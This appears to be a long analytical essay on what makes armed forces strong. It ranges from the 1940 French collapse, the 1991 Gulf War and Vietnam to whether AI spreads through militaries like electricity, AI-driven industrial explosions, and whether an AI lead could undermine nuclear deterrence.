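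The French high command expected the main German attack to come through central Belgium. When Germany invaded on 10 May 1940, the French sent their best mobile forces north, including an army they had earlier held in reserve. Seven of Germany's ten armoured divisions came through the wooded hills of the Ardennes, further south, and reached the River Meuse around Sedan and Dinant. The French troops at Sedan were mostly older reservists in a shallow position they had not finished fortifying. German infantry crossed the river on 13 May after hours of bombing, and the French counter-attacked too late and piecemeal.

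The Allies had almost nothing behind Sedan to stop the German tanks. On 16 May Churchill asked the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, where his strategic reserve was, and Gamelin replied that he had none. Four days later the Germans reached the Channel and cut off the Allied armies in Belgium.

Biddle's theory explains this far better than output does. A deep defence with strong reserves can survive a breakthrough by slowing the attackers while fresh troops arrive. The French had given up that protection to move into Belgium. Their tanks were as good as German tanks in several respects, but many were scattered among the infantry and lacked radios.

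Luck also played a part, since Germany changed its plan late, and at some risk, to attack through the Ardennes. Under the earlier plan, its main force would have met the best Allied troops in Belgium. The modern system explains why a breakthrough could destroy the French army, but it doesn't fully explain why the French put their reserves in the wrong place. Similar methods failed to bring Germany a quick victory over the Soviet Union in 1941.

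### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out in early 1991 after almost six weeks of bombing and four days of ground fighting. Any measure of economic strength would have correctly predicted that the coalition would win, but not how few soldiers it would lose. Biddle estimated that 240 of the coalition's 795,000 troops died, or about one in 3,300. Iraq had several hundred thousand troops, thousands of tanks and recent experience of a long war against Iran.

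Many people concluded that new technology had transformed war. American tank crews had thermal sights, which detect heat, so they could see through darkness, smoke and blowing sand at much longer range than the Iraqis could. American shells could pierce Iraqi armour at long range. Satellite navigation let whole divisions cross empty desert without getting lost, and guided bombs destroyed tanks and bunkers before the ground attack began.

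Biddle thought this technology would have been less effective without Iraqi mistakes. Iraqi crews often piled sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The loose sand could not stop an American shell, and the pile showed where the tank was. Some units of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, did not post lookouts far enough forward, so American tanks surprised them. Biddle also pointed to US Marines who attacked in older M60 tanks without thermal sights and still lost very few people.

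He tested the argument with computer simulations of 73 Easting, a battle in which an American cavalry regiment destroyed a much larger Republican Guard force. The simulations let him change one factor at a time, which is impossible with historical cases. American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis avoided their worst mistakes, and also rose when the Americans fought without some of their best equipment.

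Critics replied that technology deserved more of the credit. Even a skilled tank crew is limited if it cannot see what is shooting at it, and hiding a tank does not conceal its heat. Weeks of bombing had cut Iraqi units off from supplies and led many soldiers to desert, so those who remained may have been more competent than they looked. The bombing also weakens the comparison with the Marines, because many of the troops the Marines faced were badly supplied conscripts who wanted to surrender.

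The two sides are arguing partly about a question with no single answer. Suppose an attacker would lose the following numbers of soldiers in four versions of the same battle.

| | Old technology | New technology |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled defender | 1,000 | 800 |
| Unskilled defender | 500 | 20 |

The new technology saves 200 lives (20 per cent) against a skilled defender and 480 (96 per cent) against an unskilled one. Someone who looks only at the bottom row will credit the victory to technology, while someone who looks only at the right-hand column will credit it to the defender's incompetence. In this example, losses fall to 20 only with both the new technology and an unskilled defender.

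The simulations suggest that the real war was something like this, although their results depend on the designers' assumptions about how well people would fight. The critics are probably right that coalition technology would have beaten even a competent Iraqi army, but it is much less likely that the coalition would have lost only 240 people. Iraq's case also shows the limits of buying military power. Iraq had used oil revenue and foreign loans to buy T-72 tanks and modern air defences, but it could not buy the training to use them well.

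### Why did American wealth count for so little in Vietnam?

By 1969 the United States had more than 540,000 troops in South Vietnam, where it was trying to stop communist North Vietnam and its southern allies, the Viet Cong, from taking over. American aircraft dropped more than twice as many tons of bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia as they had in the Second World War. About 58,000 Americans died, along with perhaps a million communist soldiers. American forces left in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later.

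The United States committed only a small part of its wealth to the Vietnam War. The Congressional Research Service has estimated that the war cost 2.3 per cent of American GDP in 1968, its most expensive year, when all US military spending came to about 9.5 per cent. In 1944, military spending had been 42 per cent of GDP. The United States had a GDP many times larger than North Vietnam's, but that gap is therefore a poor measure of the resources the two sides put into the fighting.

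American aims were limited too. The government wanted to preserve South Vietnam and decided not to invade the North. Chinese troops had entered the Korean War in 1950 when American forces approached China's border, and President Johnson did not want another war with China or a nuclear crisis with the Soviet Union. So North Vietnam never had to fear the kind of defeat that Germany suffered in 1945.

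For North Vietnam's leaders, the war was about the independence and unification of their country, and they accepted losses that no American government could have survived. The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) that this difference in stakes is the usual reason strong states lose such wars. The weaker side can win without defeating the stronger side's army if it holds out until the stronger side's public no longer thinks the war is worth fighting. In Gallup polls, 24 per cent of Americans called the Vietnam War a mistake in August 1965, and 53 per cent did three years later.

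General William Westmoreland, the American commander until 1968, tried to win by attrition, killing communist troops faster than they could be replaced. That strategy would have made firepower decisive, as it had been in the world wars. But the communists started most of the firefights and could withdraw when their losses grew too high, which gave them considerable control over their losses. Roughly 200,000 young men also reached military age in North Vietnam each year. The North had few factories for bombers to destroy, and most of its heavy weapons came from the Soviet Union and China. Comparing only American and North Vietnamese output therefore leaves out the Soviet and Chinese economies, both of them large.

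Vietnam was one of many wars that the stronger side failed to win. Ivan Arreguín-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), studied conflicts since 1800 in which one side was far stronger in population and armed forces. The stronger side won 71 per cent of them overall, but only 45 per cent of those after 1950. Many of the later conflicts were wars against guerrillas in distant countries or colonies, where a great power could give up and withdraw. Material superiority has predicted the winner better when defeat would threaten both sides' survival, because both then have reason to use everything they have.

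## Does AI strengthen armies in the way electricity did?

Electricity gave armed forces radio, radar and better gunnery, and it helped their suppliers make more weapons. Many of the largest gains took decades. AI is also spreading through many parts of armed forces and industry at once, and economists have so far found only small effects on output. But some of the obstacles that slowed electricity, such as the need to rebuild factories, may slow AI less.

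### Why are general-purpose technologies different?

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, improves many industries and prompts further inventions in them. Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that such a technology keeps improving, has many different uses across industries, and works best once people have redesigned other things around it. The screw does not qualify because almost every industry uses it only to fasten things together. When factory owners merely swapped a steam engine for an electric motor, they saved little energy. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

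The two political scientists derive a theory of military change from this. They expect the benefits to take decades and to come from many separate improvements, some of them in factories. They also expect the armed forces of countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology to gain the most. Civilians have far more uses for electricity than soldiers do, so civilian firms do most of the work of developing it and employ most of the people who understand it.

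On this view, if two countries have the same income per head, the one with more electrical engineers should do better at electrifying its forces.

### What did electricity do for ships and armies?

The French used searchlights to watch the Prussian army besieging Paris in 1870, and other forces soon bought them to guard harbours and forts at night. On warships, electric circuits let one officer aim and fire all the heavy guns together. About half of the British battle fleet had this system by 1914. Radio let admirals direct ships they could not see, but their enemies could listen in. One history of naval electronics calls radio intelligence the single most important factor in defeating German submarines in the First World War.

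Few people predicted these uses. Popular writers expected electric rays that would destroy armies. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". In the 1930s the British Air Ministry, worried by rumours of a German death ray, consulted the physicist Robert Watson-Watt. He thought a death ray unlikely and suggested using radio waves for detection instead, which led to British radar. During the Second World War the main American military research office spent $128 million of its $457 million budget on radar and ways to defeat it.

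Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. By 1914, 26 years later, the British navy had only a patchy worldwide radio network. The German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938, 50 years after Hertz's demonstration.

Other examples fit the theory less well. Ding and Dafoe credit the telegraph with helping Prussia to mobilise in 1870, a year before the practical dynamo, which they treat as the start of the electrical age. The British navy began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, more than a decade before the motor that they list as the invention behind it. Their example of an army adopting electric guns late is the US Army's use of the minigun in the Vietnam War, but armies may have had little use for such a weapon earlier. The evidence for a long delay is therefore good for radio and radar but weaker for electricity as a whole.

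### How much did electric factories add?

Electric motors supplied under 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. They made it easier to arrange machines in the order the work was done, which mass production required. But the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, too late for the First World War.

Ding and Dafoe nevertheless credit cheap electricity with the growth of British aircraft production during that war. Britain had 154 aircraft in 1914, and by 1918 its factories were making 30,000 a year. Those factories also had large government orders, new buildings and American materials. Output of a new product can also grow very fast from almost nothing. Electricity was probably essential to much of this work, but that does not show how much it added to output.

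By the Second World War both sides had electric factories. Electricity's share of power in German manufacturing had reached 76 per cent by 1933, yet an American metalworker still produced at least twice as much as a German one. Electricity must have raised what each country could make, but how much electricity each used cannot explain this gap. How well firms reorganised around electricity may explain part of it, as the theory would predict.

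Electric factories raised national output (Y) and the number of weapons a country got for its money (e). Radio and gunnery control mainly improved how well forces fought, which the equation M = Y × s × e does not include.

### Was Russia short of electricians or just poor?

Russia's armed forces were willing to use electricity. They had skilled makers of electric mines, jammed Japanese radio in 1904, and were the country's largest buyers of electricity. But the civilian electrical industry behind them was small and imported its transformers and measuring instruments. When the First World War cut off those imports, Russian firms could not replace them. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two Russian armies had only 25 telephones. German commanders learned its plans from Russian messages, which helped them defeat it and take about 100,000 prisoners.

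This could also show that Russia was poor or badly run. To test that, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which needed advanced engineering but had few other uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best designs matched foreign ones. If poverty or bad organisation had been the main problem, they reason, Russia should have been just as far behind in submarines.

But it takes far fewer trained people to run 18 submarines than to give a whole army telephones, radios and operators who can use codes, and a poor country can often concentrate its best engineers on a few boats. A fairer comparison would use something that every regiment needed, such as rifles. Russia was short of those too in 1915, although the rifle is not a general-purpose technology. The case shows that a few excellent specialists cannot electrify an army, but it does not clearly show whether Russia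 was held back by a weak electrical industry or by low income.

### Horowitz's theory of military adoption

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads slowly if each unit is expensive, if it has no commercial use, or if it forces the organisation to change. Such change is hardest when it challenges what officers think their job is or affects who gets promoted.

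Aircraft carriers made both kinds of demand. The British navy invented them in 1918 but first used their planes mainly as spotters for battleships, the ships on which its admirals had built their careers. The American and Japanese navies were less committed to battleships and used carriers as floating airfields. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers this way and failed.

Some uses of AI are also easier for a force to accept than others. Project Maven, an American programme that Horowitz describes, uses software to find objects in drone video. It takes over a tedious job and threatens nobody's status. The X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier without a pilot, could have competed with pilots. The American military did not fund its further development, which Horowitz attributes to bureaucratic politics.

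Jeffrey Ding puts more weight on ordinary engineers. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Wang, 2025), he recommended teaching AI skills widely, including through community colleges, to help a country adapt. He thought the United States was better placed than China because more of its institutions could train people to fit language models to particular jobs. But that advice draws on his 2024 book, which is about economic competition, and Ding (2023) told the US Senate that his testimony on AI had less bearing on the other ways AI could affect national security.

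| | Ding and Dafoe | Horowitz |
|---|---|---|
| Main obstacle | Too few people with AI skills across the economy | Cost, and resistance to reorganising the force |
| Speed | Decades, perhaps until the 2050s | Fast if commercial AI suits military work, slower if it does not |
| Likely winners | Forces with a broad civilian AI industry behind them | Forces that can pay and are willing to change |
| Result that would count against the theory | A country with little AI industry uses AI well across its forces | Forces reorganise around AI as easily as they buy it |

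*The last row is an inference from each theory.*

The two theories overlap more than they appear to in the table. Ding and Dafoe argue against Horowitz's suggestion that commercial AI could narrow the gap between armed forces, but he presented this as one of two possibilities. The other is that the leading powers pull further ahead, either because computing is too expensive for most countries or because the most useful programs have no civilian equivalent.

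Their own history also supports him in one respect. The United States had a large electrical industry in 1899, yet its navy took about fifteen years to make full use of radio because captains did not want orders from the shore, a problem that more electricians would not have solved.

### How are armed forces using AI?

In April 2025 Ding told Wang that armed forces were still in the "very early days" of using AI effectively on a wide scale. He described Israel's use of AI to recommend targets and expected other states to copy it, with people making the final decision. A year later, in Texas National Security Review's podcast interview *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), Horowitz pointed out that armed forces have relied for decades on programs that people no longer call AI. He thought the use of AI in conventional surveillance was inevitable and already under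 way, and that AI could be in every military system in ten years.

Both descriptions fit a technology that spreads widely before it changes much. But they are weak evidence, because they come from the theories' own authors and neither measures whether forces fight better.

Faster targeting helps only if people know when to trust the program. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew more judged it better. Suppose a program recommends 100 targets and is right about 80 of them. An officer who thinks it is right 95 per cent of the time expects only five mistakes and may stop checking after finding them, which leaves 15 wrong targets on the list. This supports Ding's case for teaching skills widely, because both the program's users and its engineers need to understand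 it.

In planning, the large changes would come from software that coordinates a whole battle. Horowitz noted in 2018 that such software has few civilian equivalents, so armed forces cannot simply buy it. They would also need officers who understand both operations and programming, and promotion boards that reward them. More recently, he has worried that if a commander lets such a program choose which weapons to fire at which targets, a mistake could spread before anyone stops it.

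Drones are the best candidate for a quick gain. Horowitz observes that an American Reaper drone flown by software would look the same as one flown by a pilot on the ground. Some Ukrainian drones already carry software that can keep them on target when jamming cuts the pilot's signal. If jamming lets only 20 of every 100 drones reach their targets, and new software raises this to 40, drones from the same factories would do twice as much damage. That change might take months instead of decades, but the enemy might also learn to fool the software within months.

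Horowitz expected AI to make large numbers of cheap weapons valuable again, after decades in which rich countries had bought fewer and better ones. Cheap weapons have returned in large numbers, but cheap electronics did more than AI to bring them back. People still steer most of Ukraine's small drones.

### Has AI raised production yet?

AI would strengthen armies indirectly if it made the economy larger or weapons cheaper. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI could make countries diverge as they did after the Industrial Revolution, but calls AI's future impact uncertain.

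American figures showed little sign of such a gap by early 2026. That March, Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said productivity growth had picked up four or five years earlier, before generative AI (the kind that writes text and computer code) could have caused it. He added that "we haven't really started to see the effects" of generative AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* quotes him and cites a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025. Only 7 per cent of the firms used AI significantly, while 31 per cent used it moderately, 33 per cent infrequently and 27 per cent not at all. The most common obstacle was a lack of AI skills, as Ding would expect.

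Forecasts of how much AI will raise productivity differ enormously. The economist Daron Acemoglu combined estimates of which tasks AI could affect with estimates of how much it improves them, and concluded that it would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, used data on how people use Claude to estimate that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of American labour productivity, or about 20 per cent over ten years. The two figures are not directly comparable, because labour productivity, unlike total factor productivity, also rises when firms buy more equipment. Anthropic also has an interest in a high figure, and Acemoglu made his estimate in 2024, when AI was weaker.

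Large gains on single tasks can produce small gains in finished goods. Suppose a new missile takes six months to design and eighteen months to test and approve. If AI makes the design work three times as fast, a 200 per cent gain in the engineers' productivity, the project takes 20 months instead of 24, which is only 17 per cent sooner.

A factory still needs explosives to fill shells, however well AI plans its production. Lockheed Martin's plan to expand Patriot interceptor output takes seven years, so neither the company nor the American government seems to have expected AI to end the shortage of rocket motors and seekers soon.

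AI may help more with finding new designs. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, which speeds up the search for new drugs. Similar tools could suggest new explosives or lighter parts for missiles, but engineers would still have to make and test them.

### Chips, electricity and people

No country controls all of AI's industrial base. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for advanced AI chips, while China dominates the supply of critical minerals needed to make them. The United States and China have each used export controls to pressure the other.

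*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) puts computer chips in the same category as the nitrates that Germany needed for explosives in the First World War. In both cases a few suppliers control something essential that has few substitutes, so an enemy can cut it off. A blockade can also push the victim to develop its own supply, as German chemists did with nitrates. Ding told Wang that American controls help the Chinese firm Huawei by removing its main competitor, Nvidia, from the Chinese market. Huawei's chips used more energy, and many programmers preferred Nvidia's software, but Huawei's profits from a protected market could pay for improvements.

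Other comparisons between the two countries also point in different directions.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Share of the world's top AI researchers, by employer | 32% | 37% |
| Electricity generation (United States = 1) | 1 | 2 |

*Figures from the Council on Foreign Relations.*

The investment figures exaggerate the American lead because they leave out Chinese government spending, which by one estimate came to a total of $900 billion over a decade on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. China's spare electricity is also an advantage, since the International Energy Agency expects that data centres could more than double their consumption by 2030. But spare power is useful only if a country has the chips to use it.

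Ding's theory implies that the number of ordinary engineers matters more than the number of top researchers. Leading in research also does not guarantee wide use. Microsoft estimated that the United States ranked twenty-fourth in the share of people using generative AI in late 2025, well behind Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. But that estimate counts anyone who uses a chatbot, so it is weak evidence of how many people could adapt a model for an army.

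### What could a government take over?

A data centre should be much easier to convert to military use than a car plant. The same chips can run a shopping chatbot or a program that searches satellite images, so the owner could in principle switch them within days, whereas Ford needed more than three years to reach full output of bombers. But a switch that fast requires the army to have its software ready and its data in a form the software can use. Engineers also have to protect military systems against hacking and deception, and the staff may need security clearance.

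Extra computing power helps an army only until something else becomes the limit. Suppose a government raises the military's share of the country's AI chips from 2 to 40 per cent, giving the armed forces twenty times as much computing power. If analysts can check only twice as many images as before, the forces will get at most twice as many reliable targets.

Governments have taken control of a general-purpose technology before. During the First World War the American War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in important industrial areas so that arms factories could have more. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave American presidents power to put military orders ahead of civilian ones and to allocate materials, services and facilities. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make companies report on their largest AI training projects, though President Trump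 revoked the order in 2025. China's national defence mobilisation law of 2010 gives its government broad powers to requisition civilian property.

It is less clear that a law written for factory goods could make a company retrain a model to do something its owners oppose. The company's staff can also resist, as in 2018, when Google decided not to renew its Project Maven contract after thousands of employees protested. A government could take over the building and the chips, but it would still need many of the people who run them. Germany tried to keep men in war work by law during the First World War, with little success.

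American companies have increasingly looked abroad for data-centre sites, partly because of opposition at home. A president could give orders to the company, but at a foreign site the host country would control the land and the power supply.

### Where does the comparison with electricity fail?

A company can copy a trained AI model onto other suitable computers at almost no cost, whereas a country that wanted more generators had to build each one. An improved model could therefore reach every military unit with the right equipment almost at once, unlike radio, which navies had to install ship by ship.

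Copying also helps rivals catch up, because they may be able to steal a model or download a published one. Google released its AI programming tools to everyone in 2015. But owners can keep a model on their own computers. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the preview of its Mythos model to a group of organisations, because it feared that others would use the model for cyberattacks.

Running the copies takes computing power. In 2018 Horowitz wrote that a finished program needs far less of it than training did. That is still true of a single copy, but serving a large model to millions of people takes many chips. Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips for running models as well as for training them. A poor country that obtained the world's best model might have only enough chips to use it for a few tasks.

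Ding and Dafoe get their date of the 2050s by adding electricity's delay of about four decades to the early 2010s, when the breakthroughs in AI came. They accept that such delays may be getting shorter. Electricity needed new power stations, cables and factory buildings, while AI can use computers and networks that already exist. Their date therefore looks late for software that fits into equipment forces already have, though it is more plausible for changes that require new factories or a reorganised army.

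AI differs most from electricity in how armies would get the skills to use it. Much of the delay in electrifying armies came from training electricians. Advanced AI would have the abilities of skilled people, so it could write the military software itself and teach officers to use it. A large supply of engineers would then bring much less of an advantage than Ding expects. The obstacle Horowitz describes would remain, because commanders would still have to decide how much authority to give up.

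## Could AI-run factories give one state military dominance?

The United States took six years to nearly double its output around the Second World War. Some researchers think AI-run factories could double a country's industry every year, and later much faster. A state that reached that pace a year before its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate all others. But rivals could copy the leader, attack it before its lead grew too large, or threaten it with the nuclear weapons they already have. No such factories exist yet, so both sides of the argument rely on models and analogies.

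### The industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is a hypothesised period in which AI-run robots and factories build more of themselves at a rising rate. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect it to begin after an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up research on AI itself. It would be slower than the intelligence explosion at first, because a company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends but would need years to build millions of robots, even from a perfect design.

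At first, people would still do the physical work and AI would direct them. Workers would carry phones or other sensors, and AI would use the data to advise each of them and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains. Workers become about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Firms become about three times as productive, roughly the gap between the top firms and the average. The number of manual workers doubles as people who have lost office jobs to AI move into factories. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which they round to about ten.

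A tenfold increase in output is probably too high an estimate, because more and better workers would still have to share the same machines. If labour has a weight of 0.7, as Ristuccia and Tooze assumed for metalworking, the two doublings of labour raise output 2.6 times instead of four, and the total increase falls to about eightfold. Some top firms also owe their lead to better equipment, which advice cannot supply. German firms made gains of nearly this size on the Ju 88 bomber, but that was a single new product.

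Robots would then gradually replace the human workers. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make other machines, until the network could reproduce everything in it, without any single robot having to copy itself. The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate, using two methods, that it could double in about a year with today's machines and unlimited AI labour.

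- **From factories.** American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the paper prints both figures as billions). If all of that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Factories that ran day and night under expert AI management might need only one.
- **From wages.** A robot that did the job of a $40,000-a-year labourer, but worked three times as long and twice as well, would produce $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Building the extra factories would raise the doubling time to between one and two years, and replacing paid engineers with AI might bring it back to about one.

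Both methods leave out a lot. Much of what American manufacturers make is food, medicine and other goods that cannot be used to build factories, and a robot industry also needs mines, power stations and roads. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods. In one passage of their appendix, they put the first doublings at "a few years". They point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high, so two years seems a safer guide than one.

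Growth would speed up only if robots became cheaper to build. In other industries, costs have typically halved after output doubled one to ten times, and the figure for the whole economy is three doublings. Davidson and Hadshar expect the cost of robots to halve after one to five doublings, and the number of robots would then grow twice as fast. On the learning curve for wartime aircraft, costs halved after almost exactly three doublings. But Lafond and colleagues attributed only about half of the wartime fall in costs to experience. If that is also true of robots, halving their cost would take about six doublings.

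The last stage is nanotechnology, in which machines too small to see build larger things. Small organisms reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest plausible doubling time. They also calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as a human body, a billion times the number of humanoid robots built so far. Learning curves from existing industries are very weak evidence about growth on that scale, and the doubling times of animals don't include the time needed to build power stations.

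### What is a one-year lead worth?

Suppose a leader's robot industry starts at size 1 and at first doubles every 12 months, with the doubling time halving after every three doublings. A rival follows the same path one year later. The last two columns show what share of its output the rival must put into weapons to match a leader that puts in 5 or 20 per cent.

| Year | Leader | Rival | Ratio | To match 5% | To match 20% |
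|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2:1 | 10% | 40% |
| 4.5 | 64 | 16 | 4:1 | 20% | 80% |
| 5.25 | 512 | 45 | 11:1 | 57% | 226% |

If the doubling time stayed at 12 months, the ratio would stay at 2:1. It rises because the leader always reaches the next, faster stage first. Something must slow this growth before year 6, when the leader's industry would otherwise become infinitely large.

A rival can offset a smaller economy by spending a larger share of it on its military, as M = Y × s × e implies. At year 3 it can match a leader that spends 20 per cent by spending 40 per cent itself, about what Ukraine spends now. At year 4.5 it needs 80 per cent, slightly more than Japan managed in 1944. By year 5.25 it could not match that leader even with its whole output, but it could still match one that spent only 5 per cent.

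Mobilisation also slows growth, because robots that build weapons are not building more robots. If a rival switches 40 per cent of its output from building factories to building weapons, its doubling time rises from 12 months to 20. This may make it safer this year but leave it further behind the next. The leader faces the same choice, and if it waits too long to build weapons, it could lose to a smaller rival that is already armed.

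If the rival can copy each improvement as soon as the leader makes it, both double at the same pace and the ratio never rises above 2:1. A larger starting base would also help the rival. If it began with twice as many factories as the leader, it would be level at year 3 and half the leader's size at year 4.5. China's share of world manufacturing is just over twice America's.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

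In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could become dominant through growth alone, without attacking anyone. If every economy grows at the same steady rate, each keeps its share of world output. But if machines can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more labour, which makes more output. Growth could then speed up as the economy gets bigger. He illustrates this with the formula

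**Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)**

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time and k sets the speed. Take two economies of 60 and 40, with k = 0.001, so that the larger starts by growing at 6 per cent a year and the smaller at 4 per cent. After ten years they produce 150 and 67. After fifteen years they produce 600 and 100, and the larger economy's share of their combined output has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect advanced AI to speed up growth very much.

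Trade changes the calculation, because countries that trade grow together as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if other countries had the same technology and traded with one another, they would outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output. He thinks AI could raise the United States above that level, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Multiplying America's present ratio to the rest of the world, 1:3, by eight gives 8:3, or 73 per cent of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

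No country makes everything it needs, and making computer chips depends on firms in many countries. Davidson estimates for illustration that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. He thinks a leading country might accept this loss if its economy was going to double every few months anyway.

Davidson takes imitation more seriously. A follower can buy a robot and take it apart, steal designs, or train its own AI on the leader's. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad. If German workers used an American system to build better robots in German factories, the new robots would be in Germany. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through an alliance that extends today's chip export controls.

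### RAND's model of economic dominance

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, simulates a leading bloc and a following one to see when an early lead lasts. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in computing hardware. Leaving out the initial head start, the gap in quality changes each year according to

**change in quality gap = λ × quality gap + β × gap in use**

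If λ is negative, imitation tends to close the gap. If λ is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, as in an intelligence explosion. A leader can pull ahead even when λ is negative if it keeps spending its extra income on hardware, or if wider use improves its AI quickly enough. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. That share ranged from 39 to 62 per cent, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. In about a fifth of the runs, the two blocs were converging.

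These percentages depend heavily on the range chosen for λ, which ran from −0.30 to 0.50. Since five eighths of that range is above zero, about 2,500 runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start. Nearly four in five of those (1,942) reached the hundredfold gap, compared with only 82 of the other 1,500 or so. The upper limit for λ is a guess, based partly on the assumption that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would stay out of its rival's reach. The model therefore shows what an intelligence explosion could do to the balance between two economies, but not how likely such dominance is. Sytsma also says the results are not forecasts.

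The model also lets the follower respond once the leader's income is five times its own. The follower's most forceful policy is to restrict the leader's access to chips and supply chains. This policy prevented the hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without an intelligence explosion, but only 12 per cent of those with one. Acting early mattered more than acting forcefully. But a follower with a fifth of the leader's income might not have that much influence over the leader's supply chains.

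Sytsma warns in a summary of the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, that the model covers income, not military power. Britain dominated European industry in the mid-nineteenth century without conquering the continent.

### Would faster research be enough?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argues more directly that AI could give one state military dominance in Situational Awareness, a series of essays from 2024. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive work, to act as billions of tireless scientists who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American technological lead over Iraq in 1991, and that even a few months might be decisive. He also expects robot factories to add millions of interceptors and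 billions of drones.

The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than he suggests, because Iraq's poor tactics made American technology more effective and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Faster science is also not enough to produce weapons. If AI had designed the first atomic bombs in a day, the United States would still have had to build the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which took most of the Manhattan Project's money.

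*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also predicts a century of technological progress in a decade, with the largest speedup in mathematics and computer science and the smallest in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Most weapons need physical tests, so software and planning would probably improve years before missiles did.

### Can AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

A state with ten times its rival's industrial output could still lose its largest cities to nuclear retaliation within hours. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) therefore says that a decisive military advantage would require a way to undermine that retaliation. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would provide one. He suggests that better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage them, and thousands of interceptors could be available for each missile that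 survived.

Finding submarines depends partly on how many underwater drones a state can build. Suppose submarines patrol 5 million square kilometres of ocean, and a drone can detect one from 5 kilometres away. Each drone covers about 79 square kilometres, so watching the whole area takes about 64,000 drones. If quieter submarines cut the detection range to 1 kilometre, it takes 1.6 million. Robot factories might make even that many affordable. But radio hardly travels through sea water, so it would be difficult for the drones to transmit their detections, and the defender could destroy them or send out decoys.

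The attack would also have to work almost perfectly. If a rival has 200 warheads, and the attacker destroys 99 per cent before launch and intercepts 90 per cent of the rest, each warhead has a one in 1,000 chance of arriving. If the warheads succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18 per cent. They might not, because a cyberattack on the rival's command system could stop them all, or one mistaken assumption by the attacker could leave every submarine untouched. No government could fully rehearse the attack to find out which was more likely.

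Specialists disagree about how far AI could overcome these problems. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could threaten nuclear deterrence. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that AI probably would not end it.

A leader might cause a crisis without having any of these capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that deterrence could break down if a state merely believed that its enemy could find its warheads. That state could build more warheads, hide them better, or prepare to launch at the first warning. Launching on warning is the quickest response, but it makes an accidental war more likely. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018) reports a similar worry among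 RAND researchers, who thought the main danger was that AI would encourage people to take catastrophic risks.

A disarming strike seems possible only for a state that stays far ahead long enough to build and deploy an enormous number of sensors and interceptors. Smarter AI alone is unlikely to be enough.

### Would rivals attack first?

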